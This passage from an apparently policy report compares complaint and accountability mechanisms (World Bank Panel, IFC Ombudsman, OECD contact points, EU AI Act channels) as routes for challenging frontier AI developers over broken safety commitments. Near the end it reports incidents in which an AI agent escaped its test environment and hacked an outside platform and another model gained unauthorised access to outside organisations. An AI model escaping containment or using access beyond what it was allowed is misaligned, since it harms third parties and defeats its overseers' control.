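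The Panel has received about seven complaints a year since 2018, slightly fewer than the Aarhus committee. The number of separate disputes is lower, because nine complaints in 2019 were about the same flood-protection project in Poland. A complaint body for frontier AI that accepted filings only from people directly harmed might also have a small caseload, though a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could lead to many more complainants than a dam.

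Accountability Console's *Inspection Panel*, a public database of complaints, lists about 160 cases up to August 2023, including a few duplicates. Just over half closed "without outputs", 37 closed with outputs, 29 closed with outputs "outside process", and the other ten were still active or in monitoring.

These labels show how often the process produced a result, such as an investigation or an agreement, but not whether anyone was better off. Some of the cases without outputs were complaints that the Panel could not accept, such as those marked as not registered, so the figures don't mean that half of all valid complaints failed. The 29 cases with results outside the process suggest that a complaint can get a response even when the Panel never completes a formal review.

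### A road in Uganda

Bradlow and Hunter count a road project in Uganda among the successes. The Bank was paying to upgrade a road in the west of the country, and in December 2014 people living along it complained to the Panel about harm from the construction. They alleged, among other things, that men working for the contractor had sexually abused girls from nearby villages.

The Bank cancelled its funding a year later, before the Panel had reported. In 2016 the Panel found serious failures to follow the Bank's policies. Staff had not properly planned for the risks of bringing many male workers into poor rural communities, and had supervised the project badly. The Bank then supported services for the children who had been abused and set up a task force on gender-based violence to improve its other projects. It also published new advice on managing an influx of workers, but the Panel cannot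 enforce this advice because it is a guidance note.

The case led to a halted payment, help for some of the victims and a change in how the Bank treats similar risks elsewhere. Few complaints achieve all three. This was possible because the victims' families and neighbours knew what had happened, the abuse was hard to dispute or excuse, and the Bank could press the government and the contractor by withholding money. Cancelling the funding did not in itself help the girls, and it left the community with an unfinished road. A case about a skipped AI safety test might have no outside funder that could withhold money.

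### A coal plant in India

The Inspection Panel covers only the Bank's lending to governments. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), which belongs to the same group, finances private companies, and complaints about it go to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, a separate body the group created in 1999. The Ombudsman accepts complaints from individuals, offers mediation, investigates whether the IFC followed its own standards, and monitors the action plan afterwards. Unlike the Panel, it also recommends what the IFC should do.

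In 2008 the IFC agreed to lend $450 million for a large coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat. The loan agreement required the company that owned the plant to meet environmental and social standards. In 2011 an association of local fishing people complained to the Ombudsman that the plant was destroying their livelihoods, partly by discharging hot water into the sea. The Ombudsman reported in 2013 that the IFC had not made sure the company properly considered the plant's effects on fishing families who lived on the shore for part of each year.

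The IFC disputed much of the report. Its action plan was mostly further studies, and in later monitoring the Ombudsman found that the IFC had still not dealt with most of the problems. Bradlow and Hunter say that the finding was ignored. The Ombudsman had no way to make the IFC pay compensation or enforce the conditions of its own loan.

Some residents, including a fisherman named Budha Ismail Jam, then sued the IFC in 2015 in Washington, where it has its headquarters. Lower courts dismissed the case because they thought a 1945 US law gave international organisations complete immunity. In February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled seven to one in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that such organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities.

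Despite this victory, the residents did not get a trial. Foreign governments lose their immunity only if the case is based on commercial activity in the United States, and the lower courts, including an appeals court in 2021, decided that this case was based on what had happened at the plant in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. After eleven years, the fishing families had a finding in their favour and an important precedent, but no compensation from the IFC.

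AI developers do not have the World Bank's immunity as an international organisation, so a complainant with a finding against a developer might do better in court, at least if the broken commitment was also a legal duty.

The Ombudsman's more recent figures look better. CAO (2025), its annual report, says that the IFC's action plans adopted 88% of the Ombudsman's compliance recommendations. The office handled 63 cases in the year to June 2025 and closed a record 18, five of them through mediated agreements. But the 88% figure measures what the IFC agreed to do, and part of the problem in the Mundra case was that an action plan did not repair the harm.

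### When the board rejects a finding

In June 2026 the IFC's board rejected the Ombudsman's finding that the IFC had broken its own safeguard policies by backing Cambodian microfinance lenders that used aggressive debt-collection practices. The Ombudsman's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned the day after the board announced its response, according to *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (Dooley, 2026).

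More than 60 nonprofits and development-finance experts called the decision a dangerous precedent. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), an opinion piece by two staff members of the advocacy group Accountability Counsel, said no World Bank Group board had overruled the Ombudsman before. These groups help communities bring complaints and are not neutral. A board may have good reasons to think its investigators made a mistake, but if it overrules them without good reasons, the people harmed have nowhere to appeal within the institution.

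In the Mundra case, the IFC's management resisted a finding but did not overturn it, while in the Cambodia case the board rejected the finding. Reporting to a board protects investigators from the managers whose work they examine, but not from the board. This problem could be worse at an AI company, because its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, whereas the Bank's directors represent governments, some of which speak for the people affected.

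### Mediation, then a merger

The Board has changed the complaint system several times since 2020. In March 2020, it agreed to add mediation, give people longer to complain and allow independent checks on action plans. Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2 year standoff* describes a long dispute before that decision. The Board put the Panel and the new Dispute Resolution Service in a single office, the Accountability Mechanism, under an Accountability Mechanism Secretary.

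That arrangement lasted less than five years. In January 2025, after a review of the reforms, the Board abolished the secretary's post and made the Panel and the mediation service separate units that each report to it. The stated aims were greater independence and efficiency (Inspection Panel, 2025). The resolution of March 2025 put the change into effect.

Six months later, the boards of the World Bank Group appointed two experts, Charles Di Leva and David Fairman, to consider whether to combine the Panel, the mediation service and the Ombudsman. The boards' reasons included making the system easier for complainants to understand and matching a wider effort to run the group's institutions as one. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) lists cost-effectiveness among the possible benefits, but also records that the boards did not want existing policies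 weakened or independence lost.

Advocates disagreed about whether a merger was needed. In Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*, the organization's policy director, Stephanie Amoako, said the draft made clear that the existing bodies were generally working well. Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* argued that the reform could help the group overcome its persistent failure to provide a remedy, provided that it strengthened existing protections.

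Bradlow and Hunter thought a merger was feasible but warned that a badly handled one could produce a less independent and less effective body. They proposed two separate units covering the whole group, one for compliance reviews and one for mediation. The compliance unit would keep a three-member panel that the board appoints. They argued that three people can resist pressure from management better than one, and that a panel's reports are more credible because its members have to reach consensus. The head of mediation would report to the Bank's president, which they thought could encourage the Bank to settle disputes earlier.

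In May 2026 civil society organisations asked the Board to postpone any decision on the structure in a statement published by Urgewald, *We Fear the Demise of Accountability at the World Bank Group* (2026). On 8 June the boards approved merging the existing bodies into one Independent Accountability Mechanism under a single director general. According to World Bank (2026), it will report directly to the boards, independently of management, and will handle compliance, mediation and advice. The existing bodies will continue under their current rules in the meantime, and the change will not affect open cases.

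The boards chose one body instead of the two that Bradlow and Hunter had proposed. They have promised that the new rules will not be weaker than the old ones, but they approved the merger before anyone had written those rules. The public did not see the task force's final report until after the vote. Bradlow told Bretton Woods Project that the decision left it unclear whether the new structure would include a truly independent panel or compliance unit.

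Much depends on who becomes director general of the merged body. The Ombudsman's policy requires civil society representatives on the committee that selects its head, and more than 50 organisations asked the Board to follow the same practice for the new post. Ibrahim Pam, who chairs the Inspection Panel, also became acting head of the Ombudsman on 2 August (Dabang, 2026, *Nigeria’s Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office*). He will do both jobs until the boards appoint a director general.

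## OECD National Contact Points: complaints against companies under voluntary standards

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies on how to behave responsibly. They cover human rights, employment, the environment, bribery, consumer protection, disclosure and other subjects. Governments adopted the first version in June 1976, and 52 countries now follow the Guidelines. Each country must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies that may not have observed them. Contact points have existed since 1984 and have taken complaints since 2000.

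Of the three long-running mechanisms, only the National Contact Points examine companies directly. In the Mundra case, for example, the World Bank Group's Ombudsman examined the lender rather than the company that ran the power plant. A contact point could take a complaint about OpenAI or Anthropic just as it could take one about a mining company. But the Guidelines are voluntary, companies may decline to take part, and a contact point cannot fine them or order compensation.

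Interested people and organisations from any country can complain about a company that operates in or from the contact point's country, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the annual report on the system. In 2023 two members of the French parliament complained about working conditions and other problems at Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer, which suggests that a complainant need not be a victim. The process is free. Accountability Toolkit's *NCP Complaint Pathfinder*, a guide for complainants, says they cannot file anonymously but can ask the contact point to keep their identity confidential.

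Contact points are independent of the companies they examine, but few are independent of their governments. Twenty of the 52 are made up of officials from a single ministry, and only four of outside experts. Most give business groups, trade unions or NGOs a seat on their main body or an advisory one, but business has a seat in 43 countries and civil society organisations in only 33. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may not want its own officials to criticise the country's leading developer. Contact points must now undergo regular reviews by their counterparts abroad, but have struggled to carry out recommendations that involve restructuring or more money.

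Most National Contact Points are also very small. The network has the equivalent of 93 full-time staff, fewer than two per country on average, and the smallest contact point has a tenth of a full-time post.

### From coordination to follow-up

The procedure has five steps. The first, coordination, applies only when a complaint involves more than one country in the system. The contact points concerned decide which of them will lead. In 2025, contact points closed 15 cases in which the company's home country and the country of the alleged harm were different members of the system. The home country led in about two-thirds of them. According to the OECD, this is because complainants often want a company to change its policies, which it does at headquarters.

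By that logic, the American contact point would lead on complaints about most frontier AI developers. It already receives the most complaints, 16% of the total over the past three years. However, complainants can also turn to contact points in other countries. The Dutch contact point led a case about the worldwide practices of Uber, an American company, and the French one examined Shein, whose home countries are outside the system.

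In the second step, initial assessment, the contact point decides whether the issues deserve further examination. It can accept part of a complaint, as the Canadian contact point did with one about East Africa Metals, a mineral exploration company working in Ethiopia. A Canadian NGO alleged that the company was linked to abuses in the Tigray conflict through the taxes and fees it paid to the Ethiopian government. The contact point agreed to examine only whether the company had a human rights policy and had properly checked the risks of its business. A reviewer of AI developers might make a similar choice, since it is easier to establish whether a company assessed a risk than whether it contributed to a distant harm.

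The third step is "good offices", which usually means mediation. Many agreements are confidential, but they can include compensation, continued talks or better checks on risk. OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*, the annual report for 2024, describes an agreement between an international trade union federation and the Swiss bank Lombard Odier. The union said that a Cambodian hotel operator in which the bank had invested was dismissing strikers and that strikers had been jailed. The bank signed a joint commitment on human rights and agreed to join a plan for investors to press the operator together, which is less than the strikers would have wanted from the hotel.

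The contact point then concludes the case with a public statement. It may recommend changes and, if the parties have not agreed, may also choose to issue a determination, the OECD's term for a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. Only seven contact points have issued determinations in the past three years. Contact points that issue them can do so without the company's cooperation, and a company's refusal to engage is one of the most common reasons for issuing one. In most countries, though, a company that refuses to engage is unlikely to face anything stronger than recommendations.

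Finally, contact points should follow up on agreements and recommendations where relevant, usually about a year later.

### How complaints ended in 2025

Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58, set in 2020. Individuals filed 71% of them, up from 23% a year earlier, while the number from NGOs and trade unions changed little. Offices with one or two staff may struggle to handle the increase.

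In the same year contact points closed 56 cases, many of them filed years earlier. They had accepted 30 of these at initial assessment and rejected 26. The acceptance rate was 86% for NGOs, 63% for trade unions and 39% for individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals struggle to build a viable case and may misunderstand what a contact point can do. The numbers are small (14 NGO cases and 28 from individuals), but individuals also had the lowest rate in 2024. Even if everyone had the right to complain about AI developers, it might work mainly for organisations with the staff to prepare a case.

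Seven of the 56 closed cases ended in an agreement. Another seven ended in a finding, and each time the contact point found that the company had not observed the Guidelines. Together, these 14 cases made up a quarter of all closed cases and just under half of the 30 accepted cases. Nearly all the other accepted cases ended in recommendations without a finding.

Contact points choose when to issue findings, and they may see less need for one when the company has behaved well. This may explain the absence of any finding in a company's favour. They do sometimes clear companies in part, as in one mixed finding among the five issued in 2024.

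The OECD reports that mediation took place in 40% of accepted cases and led to agreement in 25% of those, or twelve mediations and three agreements. The other four of the seven agreements must have come about in some other way, perhaps through direct talks. In 2024 there were also seven agreements, only four of them after mediation, and in two cases the parties had settled outside the process.

Mediation has become less successful, producing eight agreements from eleven attempts in 2023, four from seven in 2024, and about three from twelve in 2025. The OECD is pleased that more companies now engage. Companies' refusal to do so explained 64% of the cases that ended without agreement in 2023, but only 39% in 2025. However, a company gives up little by attending, and the extra attendance has not yet led to more settlements. An AI developer worried about its reputation might prefer a long, confidential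 mediation to a public refusal.

Cases that contact points concluded in 2025 took an average of 883 days, or about 29 months. This was about six months faster than the year before but still about twice the 12 to 14 months the OECD recommends. AI developers revise their policies often, so a finding after 29 months would probably concern a policy the company had since replaced several times and a model few people still used.

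Follow-up is even less consistent. Contact points planned follow-ups for 16 of the cases concluded in 2024, but reported only six follow-ups on recommendations in 2025. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the remaining two cases, the contact point recorded each side's account without deciding who was right.

### Uber and the deactivated drivers

In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, a federation of drivers' groups, complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber. The alliance alleged that Uber had not properly examined how its business affected drivers' health, pay and hours, or how it blocked and deactivated their accounts. Deactivated drivers can no longer get work through the app, and software plays a part in some decisions to block or deactivate accounts.

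The two sides never reached mediation because they could not agree on what it would cover. The contact point then examined the complaint and published its findings in May 2025, more than four years after the filing. It found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three ways. The company had not done enough to address the risk that drivers earned less than a living wage. Its deactivation practices did not meet the standards for transparency, non-discrimination and giving people an effective way to complain. Uber also had not properly involved drivers and their representatives in decisions that affected them.

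Of the OECD's recent examples, this is the closest to a review of an AI company. In the OECD's summary, the finding on deactivation concerns the safeguards around the software. The summary mentions the risks of algorithmic decisions and "alleged racial bias", but does not say the contact point established that the software was biased. A small office could therefore find fault with an automated system without proving how it worked inside. Drivers also knew when they had lost their accounts, so they could supply evidence, unlike outsiders complaining about a skipped safety test.

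The contact point recommended, among other things, that Uber work towards a living wage for drivers, and planned to check progress after a year. It could not order the company to reinstate or pay anyone.

### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

In 2021 Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, decided to sell its subsidiary in Myanmar to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. That July SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained to the Norwegian contact point on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar. It argued that Telenor had not properly examined the risks of the sale, consulted the people affected or disclosed enough information. The company held data about its customers, and the complainants worried about who would control the business. They alleged that the buyer's owners had a history of working with authoritarian governments.

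This time mediation began well. The parties signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for an independent study of Myanmar's communications sector. They also agreed to explore a relief fund or similar scheme for people whose digital records put them at risk. But they then disagreed, mainly about the relief scheme, and a follow-up mediation session was called off.

In its final statement in December 2025, the contact point found that Telenor's continuing checks on human rights risks had been insufficient and that the company should actively help repair the harm. It also recommended that Telenor keep working on the relief scheme, with financial and other support for people at risk.

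The finding came more than four years after the complaint, too late to help anyone who wanted Telenor to reconsider the sale. The Inspection Panel has the same weakness because it can't halt projects. Releasing the weights of an AI model is even harder to reverse than selling a phone company, since anyone can keep a copy. To prevent such a release, a complaint body would need a much faster procedure or the power to ask the developer to wait.

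### Bonsucro and an agreement after the finding

Bonsucro certifies sugar as sustainable and has sugar companies among its members. In March 2019 three NGOs complained to the British contact point that Bonsucro had readmitted Mitr Phol, a Thai sugar group, without dealing properly with alleged human rights violations in Cambodia. They also said Bonsucro lacked an adequate human rights policy and an effective complaint procedure.

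Mediation failed, and in January 2022 the contact point found that Bonsucro had broken the Guidelines by not doing enough checks before readmitting Mitr Phol and by not using its influence over the company. It rejected the allegation about Bonsucro's complaint procedure.

In September 2024 it contacted the parties again as part of its follow-up. They resumed talks outside the process in January 2025 and later reported an agreement on the underlying issues, almost six years after the complaint. The OECD does not describe what they agreed. The timing suggests that the follow-up helped, though the parties might have talked anyway.

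The case is a good argument for follow-up, which takes fewer resources than an investigation. If the contact point had closed its file in 2022, as many others effectively do, the NGOs might have got nothing beyond a finding. The case also shows that NGOs can bring a complaint against an organisation that vouches for other companies. An AI developer's outside auditor could face a similar complaint if it approved the developer's safeguards without checking them properly.

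### Whether voluntary standards are enough

OECD Watch, an international network of civil society organisations, argues in *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) that voluntary standards alone will not make companies act responsibly. The report reviews complaints by communities and NGOs. OECD Watch accepts that many of these complaints have contributed to remedies and changed how companies behave, but says that contact points perform unevenly from country to country. It wants governments to pass binding rules.

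OECD Watch also criticises how contact points mediate. A company and a complainant may agree on better future policies while the people already harmed get nothing. OECD Watch's *Guiding role of NCP*, part of its assessment of contact points, credits only two of 51 with guiding mediation towards agreements that both advance the Guidelines and address past harm.

The OECD points out that a case without an agreement can still produce concrete outcomes, and that recommendations, findings and follow-up plans all became more common in 2025. During the Shein case, for instance, the company took steps to formalise its sustainability policy, although it disputed the contact point's analysis.

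A company can also lose government support because of a complaint. Contact points in 17% of countries tell the officials who decide on export credits, trade promotion and similar benefits which companies are involved in complaints. This could have some effect on an AI developer that wanted a government's help to sell abroad. The effect would be greater if governments also considered a company's conduct in the complaint process when buying AI systems.

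The OECD's evidence does not fully support its argument. More recommendations do not mean that companies follow more of them, and in 2025 contact points confirmed full implementation in only two cases. Bonsucro's agreement suggests that some companies may have changed without anyone checking, but without follow-up it is impossible to tell how many. OECD Watch seems right that a company with a strong reason to resist can do so, although a binding rule would bring its own delays and enforcement problems. A voluntary process seems most useful where the company cares about its reputation and the recommended change is cheap.

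### What the OECD asks of AI developers

In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which explains how companies can apply the Guidelines when they develop or use AI. The guidance divides due diligence, the process of finding and addressing harm that a company's activities might cause, into six steps. A company should build responsible conduct into its policies and management, identify and assess harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate what it has done, and help provide a remedy where appropriate.

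The guidance covers suppliers of inputs such as data and chips, companies that build or deploy AI systems, and companies that use them. Most of its practical examples are for builders, and many resemble the contents of a safety framework. The OECD suggests that companies set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate and publish their risk policies "as appropriate". It also suggests that builders secure model weights, run a programme to detect insider threats and, where the risk justifies it, test their systems by attacking them. Wang and colleagues found little public evidence of secured model weights or insider threat programmes.

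Before releasing a system, a developer should have a response plan. The plan can set out which events would lead the developer to correct or restrict the system, who would decide, and how binding the plan is. A company that is not confident it can safely train a model at the planned size could train a smaller one first. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is occurring, the OECD says it is important to stop development and deployment until the company can manage the risks. METR found similar conditions for stopping in many frameworks.

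A company's responsibility for addressing a harm depends on how it was involved. If it causes the harm, it should stop and provide a remedy. If it contributes substantially to a harm that someone else causes, it should end its contribution and help repair the damage. If it is linked to the harm only through a business partner, it should use its influence over the partner.

The guidance illustrates contribution with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. A customer previously fined for unlawful union busting uses the software to identify and dismiss employees who are organising a union. The seller has contributed because the product was likely to be misused in this way and lacked sufficient safeguards, and the buyer's record was a warning. In a second scenario, a university obtains the same software for a productivity study but uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. The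 seller has not contributed because it had no good reason to expect this.

The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that helps someone write malicious software. Under the guidance, the developer's responsibility would depend on whether it could have foreseen the misuse and what safeguards it had built. If the developer had named this risk in a published safety framework, it would be hard for it to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

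Companies also have to prioritize harms by likelihood and severity. Severity includes how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. If a system presents both an unlikely but very severe risk and a likely but milder one, the developer should be able to show that it is monitoring both. A developer therefore could not answer a complaint about a catastrophic risk simply by saying that the catastrophe was improbable.

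This guidance is less strict than a law. The OECD says its practical examples are not an exhaustive checklist and not every example suits every company. It describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" and expects efforts in proportion to a company's size, its involvement and the severity of the harm. A developer accused of ignoring one of the examples could often reply that it had chosen another way to manage the risk.

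The Australian contact point's notice *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (AusNCP, 2026) calls the guidance the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* expresses disappointment that it does not set out the many human and environmental harms of AI, or address AI's misuse by repressive governments. The OECD deliberately left the range of risks open so that the guidance would not go out of date. This makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but a complainant could more easily show that a developer had neglected a risk if the guidance named it. The guidance does include some examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, including uses that could help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

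### Bringing a broken safety commitment to a contact point

A complainant could probably use a broken safety commitment against a developer, but mainly as evidence. A contact point assesses whether a company observed the Guidelines, not whether it kept its own rules, so the complainant would have to connect the broken commitment to a standard in the Guidelines, most likely on due diligence or disclosure. Of the 120 complaints in 2025, 85 involved due diligence and 41 involved disclosure. The OECD says its AI guidance can inform contact points' decisions on alleged violations, so a complainant could cite it to show what due diligence means for an AI developer.

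The university researcher would have a weak case against Anthropic over its missing Risk Report. The researcher could argue that the company had failed to communicate how it was dealing with risks, but a report a few weeks late would be weak evidence of inadequate due diligence. A complaint about a skipped test for dangerous capabilities would be stronger. The developer would have failed to assess a severe risk, which is a central part of due diligence, and its earlier commitment to run the test would show that it had thought the test necessary. The complainant would not need to wait until somebody was hurt, because due diligence covers potential harm.

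A company cannot escape an outside standard by relabelling a commitment as a goal, as it could if only its own promises were reviewed. A developer that deleted its promise to test for dangerous capabilities would still face a complaint that it had not assessed the danger. But a developer could break a promise stricter than the Guidelines and still comply with them.

The main obstacle would be getting evidence. A contact point can ask a developer for its test results, but it is a non-judicial body and depends on what the parties are willing to provide. If the company declined to take part, the complainant would need a leaked document or a public admission. A contact point could still criticise the company for publishing too little, which is easier for outsiders to establish.

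The country where a complaint is filed would also affect the result. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral AI in Paris, and the British and French contact points have both found against organisations. For an American developer, a complainant might try a European country where the company does business, as the drivers did with Uber. The contact points would then have to agree on which of them should lead, and might give the case to the American one.

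In 2025 contact points received 13 complaints about information and communication companies, a sector that includes social media and AI. That was nearly double the sector's historical average. None of the companies named in the OECD's annual report is a frontier AI developer, so the Uber and Telenor cases are the best available guide to how contact points would handle a complaint about a safety framework. OECD Watch still advises civil society groups to use the new guidance in complaints about harm from AI.

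## The European Union's AI complaint channels and who may use them

The EU AI Act legally requires several things that developers used to promise voluntarily. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), regulates the largest developers. Unlike an OECD contact point, the Commission can demand evidence from a developer and fine it. But only certain companies and insiders have a formal way to tell the AI Office that a developer neglected a severe risk, whereas almost anyone can complain to a contact point.

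The reason is that the Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A system is a product such as ChatGPT, and a model is the trained software underneath it. Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. These companies must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These extra duties, in Article 55, are the closest thing in EU law to a safety framework.

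### Three ways to reach the AI Office

By August 2026 the European Commission had published instructions for three reporting channels, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, has compared. The broadest is a general complaints tool based on Article 85 of the AI Act. It is open to individuals and organisations, who must give their names and contact details, say where the incident happened and describe the alleged breach. They do not have to show that the alleged breach harmed them. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, confirms that public interest organisations can use the tool.

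The complaint must concern an AI system that the Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems for law enforcement and border management, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities take complaints about most other systems.

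The general complaint tool can be useful against a frontier AI developer. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December. A victim or an NGO could now complain to the AI Office if a developer's own image generator lacked such safeguards.

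The Office gives each complaint a reference number, keeps it confidential and tells the complainant if it falls outside the Office's remit. The Office may pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents. Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account in their supervision, but sets no deadline and does not oblige them to investigate or to explain why they did not.

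The second channel is for downstream providers, companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model. Under Article 89(2), an advertising firm whose writing assistant runs on another company's model can complain that the company broke Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a signed form that explains why the complainant qualifies and gives enough information to assess the allegation. Complaints cannot be anonymous here either. The Commission promises to examine the information and to tell the complainant if the complaint is ineligible.

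People with a professional connection to a provider can use the whistleblower tool that the Commission launched in November 2025. They include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report breaches of the rules on models as well as systems. The tool is the only anonymous channel, and it has a secure inbox through which the Office can ask questions and the whistleblower can follow the report's progress (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). EU law has protected people who report breaches of the Act from retaliation only since 2 August 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*).

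### Who can report a skipped safety test

Suppose a university researcher has good evidence that a developer released a model in Europe without checking whether it could help people make biological weapons. This would probably breach Article 55. The researcher cannot use the general tool, because the Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 from it. The researcher also cannot use the downstream channel, which is for those who offer an AI system built on the model, or the whistleblower tool, which is for people with a professional connection to the developer. An NGO, or a person the model had harmed, would be in the same position. In California, by contrast, the public can report critical safety incidents to the state.

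The Act leaves some room to dispute whether Article 85 covers complaints about AI models. The article, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces as it stood in July 2026, lets anyone complain about "an infringement of the provisions of this Regulation", and those provisions include the rules on models in Articles 53 to 55. But the complaint has to go to "the relevant market surveillance authority". The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that these authorities supervise AI systems, while the AI Office enforces the rules on models.

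An NGO could reply that the AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for ChatGPT, and so is also the relevant authority for the model inside it. The Commission's reading seems more natural, because the special right in Article 89(2) would add little if everyone already had it under Article 85. Lawmakers could have settled the question when they amended the Act in July, but they gave the Office new powers without changing Article 85.

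An NGO might still be able to complain as a downstream provider. *Article 89*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law, defines a downstream provider as anyone who provides an AI system that integrates a model, and a provider can offer a system "whether for payment or free of charge". Read literally, this would cover an NGO that published a free chatbot built on a developer's model. The NGO would not have to show that the breach had affected its chatbot. However, the Office might refuse to treat such a chatbot as a genuine product, and the right to complain should not depend on whether the complainant can build a chatbot.

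The same definition includes companies that build products on their own models. Article 89(2) does not expressly require the complainant to use the model it complains about, so one frontier AI developer could perhaps file against another. The Office may well require a closer connection. If it doesn't, a rival with a commercial motive would have a right to complain that members of the public lack.

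### Letters and expert alerts

Anyone can still write to the AI Office. Article 89(1) lets the Office monitor developers in whatever way is necessary, and the Commission does not need a complaint to open a case. A letter with strong evidence could therefore have the same effect as a complaint. But when the Commission opens proceedings after a downstream provider's complaint, it must let the provider comment before it closes them. Someone who sends a letter has no such right, even if the letter prompted the case.

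A researcher could also try to persuade the AI Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, most of whom work in academia, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.

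At least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Office must then launch measures or close the alert within two weeks of receiving all the information (Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts*). No complainant gets a decision that quickly. The panel can judge technical evidence that an ordinary official might not understand, and its backing would make a concern hard to ignore.

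However, Article 90 does not oblige the panel to consider or answer a letter from an NGO. An alert must also be about a risk, not just a breach. If a developer skipped a required evaluation and the model later proved harmless, the developer would have broken the law, but the panel might have no grounds for an alert.

### What the Commission can demand from a developer

Once the Commission takes up a case, it has much stronger powers than the Inspection Panel or a National Contact Point. It can request documents, evaluate a model and ask the provider to take corrective measures. *Article 101* of the AI Act allows it to fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

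The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with the developer or another provider in at least the past 12 months.

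In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It could use this power to block a planned release of model weights, whereas the Inspection Panel and the contact points cannot halt anything.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It normally has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The rules set no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a case could take as long as one before the Aarhus committee. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according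 to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Office's powers over AI systems go further in some respects. Since July 2026 it has been able to enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. A complaint from a member of the public through the general tool could prompt such an inspection, but only of an AI system.

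The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers over models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it emerged that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

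The scientific panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. On 5 December, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays American sources, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

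Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, and its definition excludes models that a company is still using for research or development. If the models that escaped were unreleased, the developers could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply. They could raise the same objection to a complaint from the public.

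The case shows that the Office can act without a formal complaint when an incident is public and alarming. A skipped evaluation is neither, so the Office would learn of it only through its own monitoring or a report from a whistleblower or downstream provider.

### The right to go to court over a privacy complaint

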